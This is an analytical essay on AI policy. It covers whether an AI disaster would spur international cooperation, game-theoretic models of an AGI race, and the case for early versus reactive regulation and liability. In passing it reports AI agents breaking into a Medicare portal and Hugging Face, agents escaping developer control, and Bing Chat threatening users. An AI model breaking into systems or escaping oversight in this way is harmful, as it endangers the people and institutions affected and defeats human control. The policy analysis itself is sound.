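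**Existing institutions.** No international body for AI combines technical expertise with the standing to bring hostile governments together, as the IAEA did in 1986. The closest are the national AI safety institutes, which have the expertise, and the United Nations, which has the membership. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN count which found that only the G7 members had joined all seven of the most important AI initiatives, and that about a hundred states had joined none.

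But an AI crisis might not need a dedicated AI institution. If trading programs froze the financial markets, the Financial Stability Board and the central banks would take charge. WHO would handle a pathogen, though the United States has left the organization. The largest gap in existing institutions' coverage is harm from agents that escape their developers' control, because no established field of diplomacy covers it.

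**Clear attribution.** Investigators traced Chernobyl's fallout to a particular reactor. With AI, they would have to establish both who caused the harm and whether AI made a difference. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) uses ten incidents to test proposed rules for raising an alarm. In one, a near miss with a chemical, biological or similar weapon, nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, and the accused already knew some toxicology. In another, people uncovered the Pravda propaganda network through intelligence work, journalism and tests of chatbots, not through the AI companies' own data.

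Attribution would probably be hardest for a pathogen. A virus's genes might not show that its maker had consulted a chatbot. The company that ran the model might find the conversation in its records, if it had kept them and was willing to look. But a careful attacker could spread the questions over several accounts or run an open-weight model on their own computer. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and similar uncertainty would make it easier for a government to blame nature or a rival if it preferred to.

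Break-ins by AI agents are easier to trace because they leave logs, though OpenAI and Hugging Face also benefited from being on friendly terms.

**Transnational harm.** AI could easily meet this condition, since models and software reach many countries at once. The incidents so far have crossed borders but haven't done the kind of damage that alarms governments. The Medicare breach was more like Three Mile Island than Chernobyl, because it caused a lot of embarrassment but little measurable harm.

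Whether a crisis speeds up cooperation also depends on which countries it harms. If an AI failure shut down hospitals in twenty poor countries, the harm would cross borders, but the governments that host the developers might send aid and leave their own rules unchanged. Wilkinson and colleagues think that a breakdown of finance or infrastructure in all the major powers offers the best prospects for cooperation. Their emphasis on equal harm seems right here, because the few countries whose agreement matters most for AI have to feel affected.

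**Political alignment** is the weakest of the five. The United States and China both see AI as a source of national power. The Cold War superpowers were at least as hostile to each other, but neither gained enough from hiding reactor accidents to justify angering its neighbours, and Mikhail Gorbachev had begun to promote openness. A similarly limited AI agreement, such as a duty to report that an agent has escaped, might also pass. But limits on training the best models would require each side to give up something it thinks it needs against the other.

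**Ready solutions.** Officials could quickly adapt the Early Notification Convention to AI incidents, though agreeing on what counts as an incident would take longer. Writing rules that make the strongest models safe would be much harder. The negotiators in Montreal could ban particular gases because industry expected to have substitutes, but frontier models have no equally useful substitute that is known to be safe.

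Under these conditions, governments would probably agree quickly after an AI disaster to warn and help one another, but slowly, or not at all, on how to prevent such disasters. The same happened with nuclear power.

### Why a warning shot might not slow the race

Tan (2026), a finance scholar, gives a more basic reason for doubt in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, arguing that even a country that fully understands the danger may keep racing.

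The model has two countries trying to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work people can. Whoever deploys first is the leader, and the other is the follower. There are four quantities:

- V is the value of AGI if it turns out to be safe.
- π is the probability that it is safe.
- D is the damage that each country suffers if it is not.
- I is the cost of deploying it.

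In the simplest version the leader gets all the value, but a disaster hits both countries equally. On average, the leader gets

πV − (1 − π)D − I

and the follower gets

−(1 − π)D

To decide whether to go first, a country subtracts its payoff if it doesn't go first from its payoff if it does. Both payoffs include the damage, so the damage cancels, and the advantage of going first is πV − I.

Suppose V is 100, π is 80%, D is 500 and I is 10. The leader can expect 80 − 100 − 10 = −30, and the follower can expect −100. Leading is better by 70, so each country wants to go first. Now suppose a warning shot convinces both countries that a disaster would be ten times as bad, with D at 5,000. The leader can then expect −930 and the follower −1,000, so leading is still better by 70.

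Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range in which countries deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by doing so. In the example, this region runs from V = 12.5 to V = 137.5. After the warning shot, the upper limit rises to about 1,260, so the region gets larger as the possible disaster gets worse.

The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on strong assumptions. The most important is that if one country doesn't deploy AGI, the other certainly will. The model covers only leading and following, and leaves out the case where both countries hold back, which would be better for both than −30 or −100.

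It is easy to put that possibility in. Say a country thinks there is a probability q that its rival will deploy if it holds back, and that otherwise nobody deploys and both get zero. Deploying is then better only if

πV − I > (1 − q)(1 − π)D

D now cancels only when q is 1. With the original numbers, the country should hold back if it thinks its rival is less than 30% likely to deploy. After the warning shot, that threshold rises to 93%. So a frightening event can make restraint sensible even when a country thinks its rival will probably deploy. It still can't help if each side is certain that the other will go ahead.

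At the other extreme, when q is 0, the formula matches Tan's formula for a nuclear standoff. In that case, worse weapons do make a first strike less attractive, because a country that waits can expect to survive. The argument therefore depends on whether the countries trust each other. Tan mentions a RAND Corporation model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which cooperation is stable once the harm from unsafe AI exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that this model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas each country now takes the other's acceleration for granted. That may be true of the United States and China, but it is a judgement about them that doesn't follow from the algebra.

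Other assumptions matter too:

- **A warning shot changes only D.** An accident would probably also make people think that AGI is less likely to be safe, and π doesn't cancel. In the example, leading loses its appeal once π falls below 10%. That would take an extremely persuasive accident.
- **Both countries are equally careful.** If a country puts its own chance of success at 80% and its rival's at 70%, it gains an extra reason to go first, worth a tenth of D. The warning shot raises this from 50 to 500, so the most worried country may race the hardest. But a country whose own AI had just caused the accident might come to think its rival was the safer one, and then the same term would be a reason to wait.
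- **The winner takes everything.** If the follower received about 44% of the value of safe AGI, the advantage of leading in the example would disappear. Open-weight models have followed the leading ones within months, so complete dominance is not certain, though a few months might be enough if AI were rapidly improving itself.
- **A disaster hurts both equally.** If the leader alone also had to pay 350 when its AGI proved unsafe, it would have no reason to go first.

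Tan proposes the last two as policies. Developers would deposit money and lose it if they deployed AGI without a safety certificate, and treaties would share the gains. Tan accepts that a warning shot could help if it was bad enough to make governments adopt such measures. But somebody would have to impose the deposit on the United States and China, which requires the cooperation that the race is said to prevent.

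The model gives good reason to doubt that fear alone will stop a race for a decisive advantage, but it is much less relevant to smaller agreements. A country doesn't fall behind by telling another that an AI agent has broken into its hospitals, and governments agreed to the Chernobyl conventions during a much longer arms race.

### A shock can teach the wrong lesson

Suppose an AI system that manages payments for several banks starts blocking transfers, and millions of people can't buy food for two days. The first reports would probably mention a technical fault. One bank might blame a supplier, and another might suspect foreign hackers. By the time investigators had traced the failure to the AI system, most people would have settled on an explanation, and the companies' lawyers would be arguing for a different one.

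People may also blame the wrong thing. Mad cow disease spread through contaminated cattle feed and had nothing to do with genetic engineering, but AI Impacts lists it, along with the cloning of Dolly the sheep, among the events that led to a backlash against genetically modified crops in Europe. A government that had lost the public's trust over mad cow disease was in a poor position to reassure people about the crops. Opposition rose by more than ten percentage points in many countries between 1996 and 1999, supermarkets removed the products, and national bans followed. AI Impacts says that it checked some of its examples less thoroughly than others, and it is hard to prove what changed people's minds.

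Governments could make the opposite mistake with AI, responding to a cyberattack or a pandemic by calling for more powerful AI for defence. A military success could have a similar effect. If one country's AI-controlled drones easily defeated another's, most defence ministries would conclude that they should buy such drones too.

Frequent small incidents can have less effect than a single large one because people get used to them. But if a disaster were too large, such as a severe pandemic, ministers would have little time to negotiate about AI, while data centres could keep running much as before.

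Rules made in a hurry can also do harm. Germany decided to close its nuclear power stations after the Fukushima accident. AI Impacts cites an estimate that radiation from the accident will eventually cause about 130 cancer deaths. Germany then burned more coal than it otherwise would have, and coal smoke kills people every year, even without a crisis. With AI, a frightened government might ban the models that its hospitals used to find vulnerabilities. It might also order a company to withdraw a product over something that competing products could also do, which Anthropic says happened in June 2026.

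A rule that follows a shock can be a good one, and it can start in a single country. In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 10 million gallons of oil off Alaska. The damage was confined to the United States, which within 18 months passed a law phasing in double hulls for tankers in its waters. Shipowners could hardly avoid American ports, and in 1992 governments made double hulls an international requirement for new tankers. A country with a large market can evidently lead others to adopt the rules it makes after its own disaster. The EU or the United States could do the same with AI if developers needed its market enough.

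### Can concern grow without a disaster?

Some campaigners think it is a mistake to wait for a warning shot, partly because they expect that people can be moved to act without one. In their view, most people who aren't worried about AI haven't paid attention to it, and anything that makes them look will help, whether it is a public statement, a wave of job losses or an incident that hurts nobody. They also think that comparisons with oil spills and reactor accidents are misleading, because politicians could wait for those disasters without risking their own lives. If politicians came to believe that AI might kill everyone, including them, these campaigners expect they would treat it more like the threat of war, which governments prepare for before they are attacked.

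The events of 2026 offer some support for this. The Hugging Face breach in July did little lasting damage, but Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* describes concern building from then on. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that had 153 million views within 36 hours. A few days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for a global slowdown. Common Dreams is a progressive opinion site that wants action on AI, and view counts don't measure political support, but Amodei made his call even though no catastrophe had occurred.

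It is harder to show that such concern leads to agreements. The Paris Call of November 2026 came after the summer's incidents, but the contacts behind it date from the G7 summit in June, before the Hugging Face breach. No government has accepted a binding limit on its own developers because of those incidents.

The history of nuclear weapons, the campaigners' favourite comparison, is less encouraging than campaigners suggest. Governments recognised the danger early. In 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it and the Soviet Union each proposed abolishing them. But the United States wanted international controls in place before it gave up its bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted it to give them up first. They never agreed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

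## Is it enough to make policy after harms appear?

Governments have seldom accepted binding limits on a technology before it did serious harm, and some people think they are right to wait. A rule written in response to a known harm can be narrow, and the people who have to obey it can see its purpose.

But the evidence about AI often arrives late. Bengio and colleagues say their evidence dilemma arises partly because researchers can't reliably predict how a new model will behave, and partly because companies keep much of what they know to themselves. Outsiders can't easily check by building a similar model, because the cost of training the leading ones has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Tests before release also miss problems. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing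 conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described an older version of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. He cited a British royal commission of the early 1900s that thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. The commission could hardly have written good rules about exhaust fumes, and planners had built cities around the car before anyone could.

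AI fits this pattern unevenly. A developer can change a closed model in a day, even after millions of people rely on it. But a developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model once it is released, and at that point people outside the company have hardly used it.

### Early rules may aim at the wrong risk

In the summer of 2024, Dean Ball, an American AI policy analyst, argued in Hyperdimensional's *The Timing of AI Regulation* that lawmakers should wait until the danger was clearer and then write a law for the risks that looked most likely. California's legislature was then considering SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the largest models. According to Ball, the bill would not have applied to any model publicly available at the time.

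Rules based on computing power show why he might be right. Some apply only to models whose training used more than a set amount of computation. But Bengio and colleagues point out that developers have since found they can make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer while it answers. So a model can now be dangerous even if its training stayed below the limit.

Ball also thought that waiting was fairly safe. For it to be a serious mistake, he argued, three things would all have to happen:

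- Models would have to leap from doing little harm to being able to cause a catastrophe.
- Nobody would be controlling them, because the developer published the weights or guarded the model badly, a competitor soon published an equivalent, or a malicious group built its own.
- Governments would have to remain indifferent while this happened, probably over 6 to 18 months.

He found the first believable and the other two unlikely.

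This list makes a disaster look less likely than it is, because only one of the four ways of losing control has to happen. If each had a 20% chance, and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. Governments could also care about the risk and still act too slowly. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, suggested during the same debate that legislation might take another 24 months after a model crossed a dangerous threshold. In that case the law would arrive between 6 and 18 months after Ball's period ended.

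His predictions have since proved partly right. He was right that the US government would not be indifferent, since it suspended Anthropic's models three days after their release. But he expected companies with closed models to be good at spotting misuse, and OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover that its own agent had broken into the Medicare portal. He also expected open developers to hold back dangerous models. None of their models has caused a catastrophe, but they have caught up with the best closed models at hacking within 4 to 7 months.

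Lawmakers who wait for a harm can still write rules that are far too broad. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions online. Kapoor and Narayanan recall this in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Congress eventually passed a narrower version, which covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime.

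Ball's advice has changed since 2024. In *What Should Be Done* (Hyperdimensional, late June 2026), he wrote that the government was right that something must be done about catastrophic risk. He would probably say that he is applying the same principles to new facts, because in 2024 he had already allowed that radically new capabilities might require new policy. He had just taken a job at OpenAI, as Page reported in *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI* (2026), although he says he was not writing for the company.

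He still has two of his older worries. The first, which he described to 80,000 Hours after working in the White House in 2025, is that people will lock in a bad arrangement while trying to prevent one. The second is that a rule keeping a model off the market will stop developers from learning how to make it safe, because they learn this largely by watching the public use it.

### Nobody can calculate the probability of an unprecedented disaster

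*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published in AI as Normal Technology in the summer of 2024, argues that there are no past cases and no reliable theory for estimating the risk of human extinction caused by AI. A car insurer can estimate the risk of an accident because many similar drivers have had accidents, and astronomers can estimate the risk from a giant asteroid because they understand the physics and have observed thousands of small impacts. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the published probabilities of AI extinction are guesses, and that a government should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

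Estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI vary widely. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and skilled forecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the forecasters gave figures close to zero. Track records don't help much in deciding whom to believe, because someone who says 1% whenever the true risk is one in a million will still look almost perfect on ordinary questions about elections or wars.

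In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, published by Lawfare, Tokson (2024) replied that governments already regulate pandemics, climate change and genetic modification without exact probabilities. He also thinks people can estimate the risk by dividing it into steps and looking for precedents for each. For example, AI already beats people at many narrow tasks, some AI systems have pursued goals their makers didn't intend, and more capable species have often driven others extinct.

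The first reply is good, but the second doesn't solve the problem. Suppose there are three steps, and reasonable people put the probability of each between 10% and 50%. Multiplying the three probabilities gives anything from 0.1% to 12.5%, a range about as wide as the one in the tournament. Tokson also relies on a survey in which, he says, most AI experts put the risk of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. The tournament's experts were much less worried, so the result depends a good deal on who is asked and how.

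Narayanan and Kapoor are right that these estimates of extinction risk deserve little weight. But not knowing the probability doesn't make it zero, and the uncertainty affects their own conclusion too. A reader of their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, asked how they could know that restrictive policies were "likely to increase x-risk" if nobody can forecast that risk. Their criticism is also about extinction, so it applies less to harms that researchers can study directly, for example by testing whether a model can break into a network.

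Their position has softened a little since 2024. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they accept that AI poses real risks of misuse and that precaution is sometimes justified. They want a higher standard of justification the more a measure has these features:

- It restricts people before anyone has shown that the harm will occur.
- It burdens companies or users who didn't cause the harm.
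- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through an emergency order.

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen the defences of hospitals, schools and power grids. They warn that governments that neglect this may be forced into harsher and less effective measures. A month later, the US government suspended Anthropic's models in a way that had all three features, which seems to support the warning. They still seem to hold their broader view, since Narayanan told Mounk in 2026 that he expects AI's big effects to take decades.

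### Strict rules can favour large firms or drive work abroad

A company with a hundred lawyers can cope with a complicated law more easily than one with two, and there is some evidence of this from data protection. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg followed more than 27,000 websites around the time the EU began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation in 2018. A week after enforcement began, the sites were using 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so the market became 17% more concentrated, and Google and Facebook gained share. Most of the effect had faded by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising.

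This argument supports exempting small firms more than it supports waiting. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. As an invented example, if complying had cost $2 million, that would have been at most 2% of the training cost. An exemption won't help a firm once it grows enough for the rules to cover it, but by then it will have money for lawyers.

It is harder to say how many AI firms would move abroad. A developer could escape a country's rules on training models by moving, but to escape its rules on selling them, the developer would have to give up its customers there. Firms moving abroad is therefore a smaller problem for countries with large markets. If many countries hold back from regulating because each fears losing firms to the others, they need an agreement, and waiting for a harm won't give them one.

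Late rules can favour large firms too. Ball reports that in June 2026, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of American companies. A start-up outside that group had to compete with firms that had the better model. Developers also lose money when access is restricted, because they recover much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period is six months, the public's 19-day loss of access to Fable 5 took up about a tenth of it.

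### Clear evidence should produce better law

In 2024 Ball expected the federal government to act if good evidence of danger appeared, pointing out how quickly it had taken control of the economy in the pandemic. He thought it was better suited than California to regulate the strongest models. With that evidence, Congress could write one well-informed national law instead of leaving each state to write its own based on speculation.

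Events in June 2026 were a fair test of part of this question. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI. One clause says that nothing in the order authorises mandatory licensing, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026). Ten days later the government suspended Anthropic's models. By the end of the month, Ball was calling the result a licensing system in all but name, in which nobody knew what a company had to do to get permission. He thought that included the officials. Hardly anyone in the administration had worked on frontier AI, and staff at the government's AI testing centre had reportedly been under orders to stop work for much of the crisis.

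Ball now works for a company that wanted to release a model, so he isn't a neutral witness. But his complaint is specific and counts against his own earlier hopes. The evidence led to national action within days, but not to a law. He adds that people in AI policy had spent three years urging the government to learn about the risks early so that it wouldn't overreact later.

Supporters of waiting can fairly answer that Congress needs more than a few months to act. The law requiring double-hulled tankers came almost 17 months after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. In the meantime, though, the United States has relied on companies' promises. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece from autumn 2026, complains that six companies had signed a non-binding commitment at the White House while the country still had no licensing system for frontier AI, no mandatory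 independent testing before release, and no public authority that could stop a dangerous project.

The evidence may also never become clear. Transformer notes that, ideally, nobody will ever have evidence of an AI catastrophe, because the point of policy is to prevent one. Tests of what models can do are a partial substitute, but people can always dispute whether a test resembles the real world.

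### Companies hold much of the evidence

Governments that demand strong evidence before they act give an advantage to whoever holds that evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that the published evidence on AI is biased in several ways, so a policy that relies on it will overlook certain risks.

Companies can choose what to disclose. In February 2023, Microsoft launched Bing Chat, which sometimes insulted and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. OpenAI has told the public more about its incidents of 2026, but it also decided which ones to describe and when. Companies influence academic research as well. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found a large majority of academic computer scientists in its sample had at some point worked for or taken money from large technology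 companies.

Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Checking whether a model makes openly racist statements is fairly simple, but checking whether it describes people of different backgrounds in subtly different ways is much harder. And harms that have never happened leave no record. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. Those nine flights were weak evidence of safety, because if the chance of disaster was about 1 in 25 on each flight, nine safe flights in a row would still have been 69% likely.

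Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence on AI with the history of tobacco. Studies in 1950 linked smoking to lung cancer, and cigarette companies then spent decades paying for research that emphasised doubt. In 1965 a cancer doctor still advised Congress not to act without a thorough understanding. American cigarette packets carried no health warning until 1966, and the Food and Drug Administration could not regulate cigarettes until 2009. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later said that demanding scientific proof was "always a formula for inaction and delay".

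The comparison is a good warning about delay, but it is unfair in two ways. The cigarette companies disputed evidence that already existed, whereas much of the evidence about catastrophic AI risk doesn't exist yet. They also denied the danger, while some AI companies publicly warn of it. Common Dreams reports that Anthropic told investors in its draft prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company can still warn about AI in general without disclosing its own failures.

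Motives don't settle whether an argument is right. Casper and colleagues criticise a well-known article in favour of evidence-based AI policy for not disclosing that five of its 17 authors had ties to companies. The authors should have disclosed those ties. But the article proposed a high standard of evidence only for policies that commit a government heavily, and Casper and colleagues accept that poor evidence can be a good reason to postpone such policies.

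### Guarding against the worst case

When nobody knows the probabilities, a government can compare the worst outcomes of its options and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Economists call this rule maximin. Tokson thinks it suits AI, because the future is uncertain and one possible outcome is a catastrophe. The numbers in this example are invented:

| | AI turns out safe | AI turns out dangerous |
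|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 100 | −1,000 |
| Restriction | 80 | −200 |

The worst outcome is −1,000 without the restriction and −200 with it, so maximin favours the restriction whether the chance that AI is dangerous is one in two or one in a billion. A government that compared average outcomes would choose the restriction only if it thought that chance was above about 2.4%.

A rule that ignores probability is useful when nobody knows the probability, but it also lets anyone win the argument by imagining a bad enough outcome. Tokson avoids this by applying the rule only where the risk of catastrophe is more than trivial. That is sensible, but somebody has to judge whether the risk is trivial, which brings back part of the disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor. Still, this judgement is much easier than choosing between 1% and 10%, and most people could probably agree on it for attacks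 on hospitals or power grids.

Restrictions can also have terrible outcomes. Ball fears that if only the government and a few powerful companies can use the best AI, they will be able to dominate everyone else. If a restriction could lead to this, and somebody values that outcome at −2,000, maximin would favour no restriction. So we can't use maximin to decide whether to restrict AI in general. It works better for narrow measures that have no disastrous outcome of their own, such as requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

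### Some harms cannot be undone or paid for

Compensating victims after a harm works well for many ordinary accidents, because the victims get money and the prospect of paying makes companies more careful. Common Dreams objects that this assumes somebody can pay for the harm, which is not true of a catastrophe. Shareholders also lose no more than they invested, however much damage the company does.

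American regulators value preventing one death at about $13 million. At that rate, a pandemic that killed 7 million people, the official toll of COVID-19, would cost roughly $91 trillion. Common Dreams puts Anthropic's expected valuation at nearly $2 trillion. If a company worth that much caused such a pandemic and paid out everything it had, it would cover about 2% of the cost. A company that expects to pay for at most 2% of the damage has much less financial reason to prevent it than one that would have to pay for all of it.

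Caution can cause irreversible harm too. If a regulator holds back a model that would have diagnosed patients correctly, some of them may die, and nobody will know which ones the model would have saved. The risk of irreversible harm is therefore a weak argument for restricting everything, but a strong one for taking extra care just before a step that nobody can undo. Publishing a model's weights is such a step, while offering the same model through a website usually isn't.

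### Courts may have no power over a foreign defendant

Even when money could repair a harm, a victim may not be able to get it from another country. Tran describes several obstacles. A court has to accept jurisdiction and decide which country's law applies. The victim then has to prove who caused the harm, even though several companies may have built, adapted and sold the system, and nobody outside them can see how it works. A victim who wins still has to collect the money.

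The Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI over a false bribery story could have faced all of these obstacles. Even if he had won at home, a 2010 US law on foreign libel judgments would have barred American courts from enforcing the ruling unless the Australian court had protected speech as well as American law does, or OpenAI would have lost under American law too.

Each obstacle also weakens the incentive to be careful. Suppose a company's AI could do $10 million of damage abroad, and the victims have a 50% chance of getting past each of three obstacles: jurisdiction, proof and collection. The company can expect to pay 12.5% of the damage, or $1.25 million. If it thinks only about money, it won't spend $2 million to prevent that damage.

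A large AI company usually has customers, offices or bank accounts in many countries, so an Australian or French court may be able to make it pay without help from America. It is much harder to collect money from a small foreign developer, a criminal who runs an open-weight model, or a foreign government. The Soviet Union, for example, belonged to no treaty on nuclear liability and paid nothing to other countries after Chernobyl. The British government compensated British sheep farmers whose land the fallout had contaminated.

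Other industries have ways to compensate people without requiring proof of fault. Under a 1957 American law, the operator of a nuclear reactor is liable for an accident even if nobody can prove it was careless. Private insurance pays first. In the original scheme, it covered up to about $60 million, and the government backed it for larger losses. During the pandemic, international organisations set up a fund that compensated people injured by COVID-19 vaccines without requiring proof of fault, including people in countries with weak courts.

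Tran considers these schemes as models for AI but sees a serious objection. Vaccines protected everyone, whereas AI companies mostly build AI for profit. If taxpayers covered the losses, companies would keep the gains and might take more risks. Making developers pay into the fund would reduce this problem. But someone would have to collect the money and set the rules before an accident, so a compensation fund is a kind of advance policy. Countries that wait until after the harm would depend on the foreign company or its government to compensate them voluntarily.

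### Rules that restrict and rules that produce information

Much of this disagreement comes from treating all early rules alike. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their AI systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a duty to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. The process rules they propose for AI mainly produce information. Developers would have to register their strongest models, report safety test results, let outsiders assess the risks, and tell the authorities about serious incidents. The law would also protect employees who reported violations.

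If a government doesn't know whether a model is dangerous, it has a reason to hesitate before banning the model, but also a reason to require the developer to test it and report the result. Mistakes in reporting rules also do less harm than mistakes in bans. A badly chosen limit on computing power could keep a useful product off the market if the rule is a ban, but if the rule only requires registration, some companies will fill in unnecessary forms.

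Companies may not produce this information unless a law requires it. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns firms against writing down dangers, because a victim's lawyer could use the documents in court. A company that investigates a risk can therefore be worse off than one that doesn't investigate. Requiring every developer to keep such records would mostly remove this disadvantage.

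Several people who disagree about restricting AI agree that policy should make more information available. Ball thinks it is a mistake to treat state transparency laws as a bigger threat than catastrophic risk. Kapoor and Narayanan support transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. In their original essay on AI as normal technology for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they proposed reducing uncertainty as a main goal of policy. Gavin Newsom, California's governor, vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, partly because he wanted rules based on empirical evidence. A year later he signed a law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents.

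Governments could still adopt many more such rules when Casper and colleagues compared countries in February 2025. Of the 15 measures they recommend, the EU had nine fully in place and five partly in place. The United States and Britain each had only one fully in place, a government institute that studies AI risks.

Casper and colleagues take the drawbacks of reporting a little too lightly. Reports take time to prepare, and companies may fill them with harmless detail. Detailed records of a model's weaknesses would also be valuable to a thief. Developers worry that governments will later use the information to justify restrictions. Casper and colleagues answer that if the evidence persuades a democratic government to go further, the system has worked. That is a good answer as long as the government has to explain its decisions, but the events of June 2026 show that it may not have to.

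The distinction can also disappear in practice. A duty to test a model before release merely produces information as long as the developer may release the model whatever the result, but it becomes a licensing requirement once an official can block the release. Ball thinks this happened to the American testing programme, which was officially voluntary. A law could reduce the danger by stating in advance who may stop a release, on what grounds and for how long.

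People still disagree about what a government should do when the information is alarming but no harm has occurred. One compromise is the if-then commitment, which sets out the response before anyone knows whether it will be needed. Information alone would have been useful in the Medicare case, because Services Australia could repair its portal once it knew about the break-in. It would be less useful to a government that learned a foreign developer was about to publish a dangerous model's weights, because that government could not stop the release itself.

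## When does waiting cost less than acting early?

A government that is unsure about a danger can estimate what a precautionary rule would cost now and what it would cost to wait for the harm and then react. The comparison needs five quantities:

- p is the probability that the danger is real.
- L is the loss if nobody does anything about it.
- C is the cost of the rule, including useful products that it delays or prevents.
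- e is the share of L that early action prevents.
- r is the share of L that a reaction still prevents.

If the government acts early, it pays C whether or not the danger is real. If the danger is real, it also suffers the part of the loss that the rule doesn't prevent. The expected cost is

C + p(1 − e)L

If the government waits, it pays for a rule only if the danger turns out to be real, but it also suffers whatever loss comes before the rule takes effect. The expected cost is

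p[C + (1 − r)L]

Setting acting early below waiting and collecting the terms with C on the left gives (1 − p)C < p(e − r)L. The left side is the expected waste on a danger that doesn't exist. The right side is the extra loss that early action can be expected to avoid. If e is larger than r, early action is therefore better when

p/(1 − p) > C/[(e − r)L]

If a reaction prevents as much as early action would, or more, waiting is cheaper however likely the danger is, short of certainty.

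Suppose a rule costs 1 whether it is adopted before or after the harm, the possible loss is 20, and acting early prevents 80% of it. For a contained harm such as the biased hiring tool, reacting afterward might still prevent 70%, because courts can order compensation. Acting early then has the lower expected cost only if the probability of harm, p, is above 1/3. For a fast cross-border harm, reacting might prevent only 20%, and the threshold falls to 1/13, or about 8%. At p = 10%, the expected cost of acting early is 1.4 in both cases, while the expected cost of waiting is 0.7 for the contained harm and 1.7 for the fast one.

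Now suppose that lawmakers design the early rule badly, so that it prevents only 30% of the loss:

| | Early rule prevents 80% | Early rule prevents 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Contained harm (reaction prevents 70%) | Act early if p is above 1/3 | Waiting is always cheaper |
| Fast cross-border harm (reaction prevents 20%) | Act early if p is above 1/13 | Act early if p is above 1/3 |

A badly designed rule raises the threshold for the fast harm to the level that a good rule had for the contained harm. Badly designed rules are common enough to take seriously. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the example of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it.

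These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured e or r for AI, although r will generally be low when the response time is longer than the harm window. L also depends on whose losses the government counts. If nine tenths of the damage from a fast harm would fall on foreigners, a government that counted only its own citizens' losses would use L = 2, which would raise its threshold from 8% to 45%.

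### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out a government's ability to react after an early rule fails. Suppose the government then incurs C again, and the reaction prevents the share r of the remaining loss. With the badly designed rule, acting early would be better for the contained harm if p were above 56%, whereas before it was never better. For the fast harm, the threshold would fall from 33% to 21%. The ability to correct a rule therefore strengthens the case for acting early. But Winter and Bullock point out that regulatory regimes tend to be harder to change than people expect.

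Unlimited losses are a bigger problem. If L is 20,000 instead of 20, early action against the fast harm is better at any probability above about 1 in 12,000, and nobody can tell whether the risk of an unprecedented disaster is 1 in 12,000 or 1 in a million. If L is infinite, any probability above zero is enough to justify it. Winter and Bullock reply that the possible benefits of AI may be just as large, since it might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. They also doubt that restricting AI in democracies would make a catastrophe less likely, because authoritarian states would continue the research. The formula can account for this second objection, because e is small if the danger comes from developers abroad, however strict the rule at home is.

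Most importantly, the formula leaves out learning. It keeps p fixed until the harm arrives, but a government may be able to find out sooner whether the danger is real.

### The value of keeping options open

A government that expects to act eventually can still benefit from waiting, because it may learn something before making a decision it can't reverse. Economists call this benefit quasi-option value, which the OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. Waiting has no quasi-option value if it brings no new information.

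Take the fast harm again, with the good early rule and p = 10%. Suppose a reliable test will show within a year whether the danger is real. If the harm can't arrive during that year, the government can wait for the result and adopt the rule only if the danger is real. Waiting has an expected cost of 0.5, compared with 1.4 for acting now, so the quasi-option value is 0.9.

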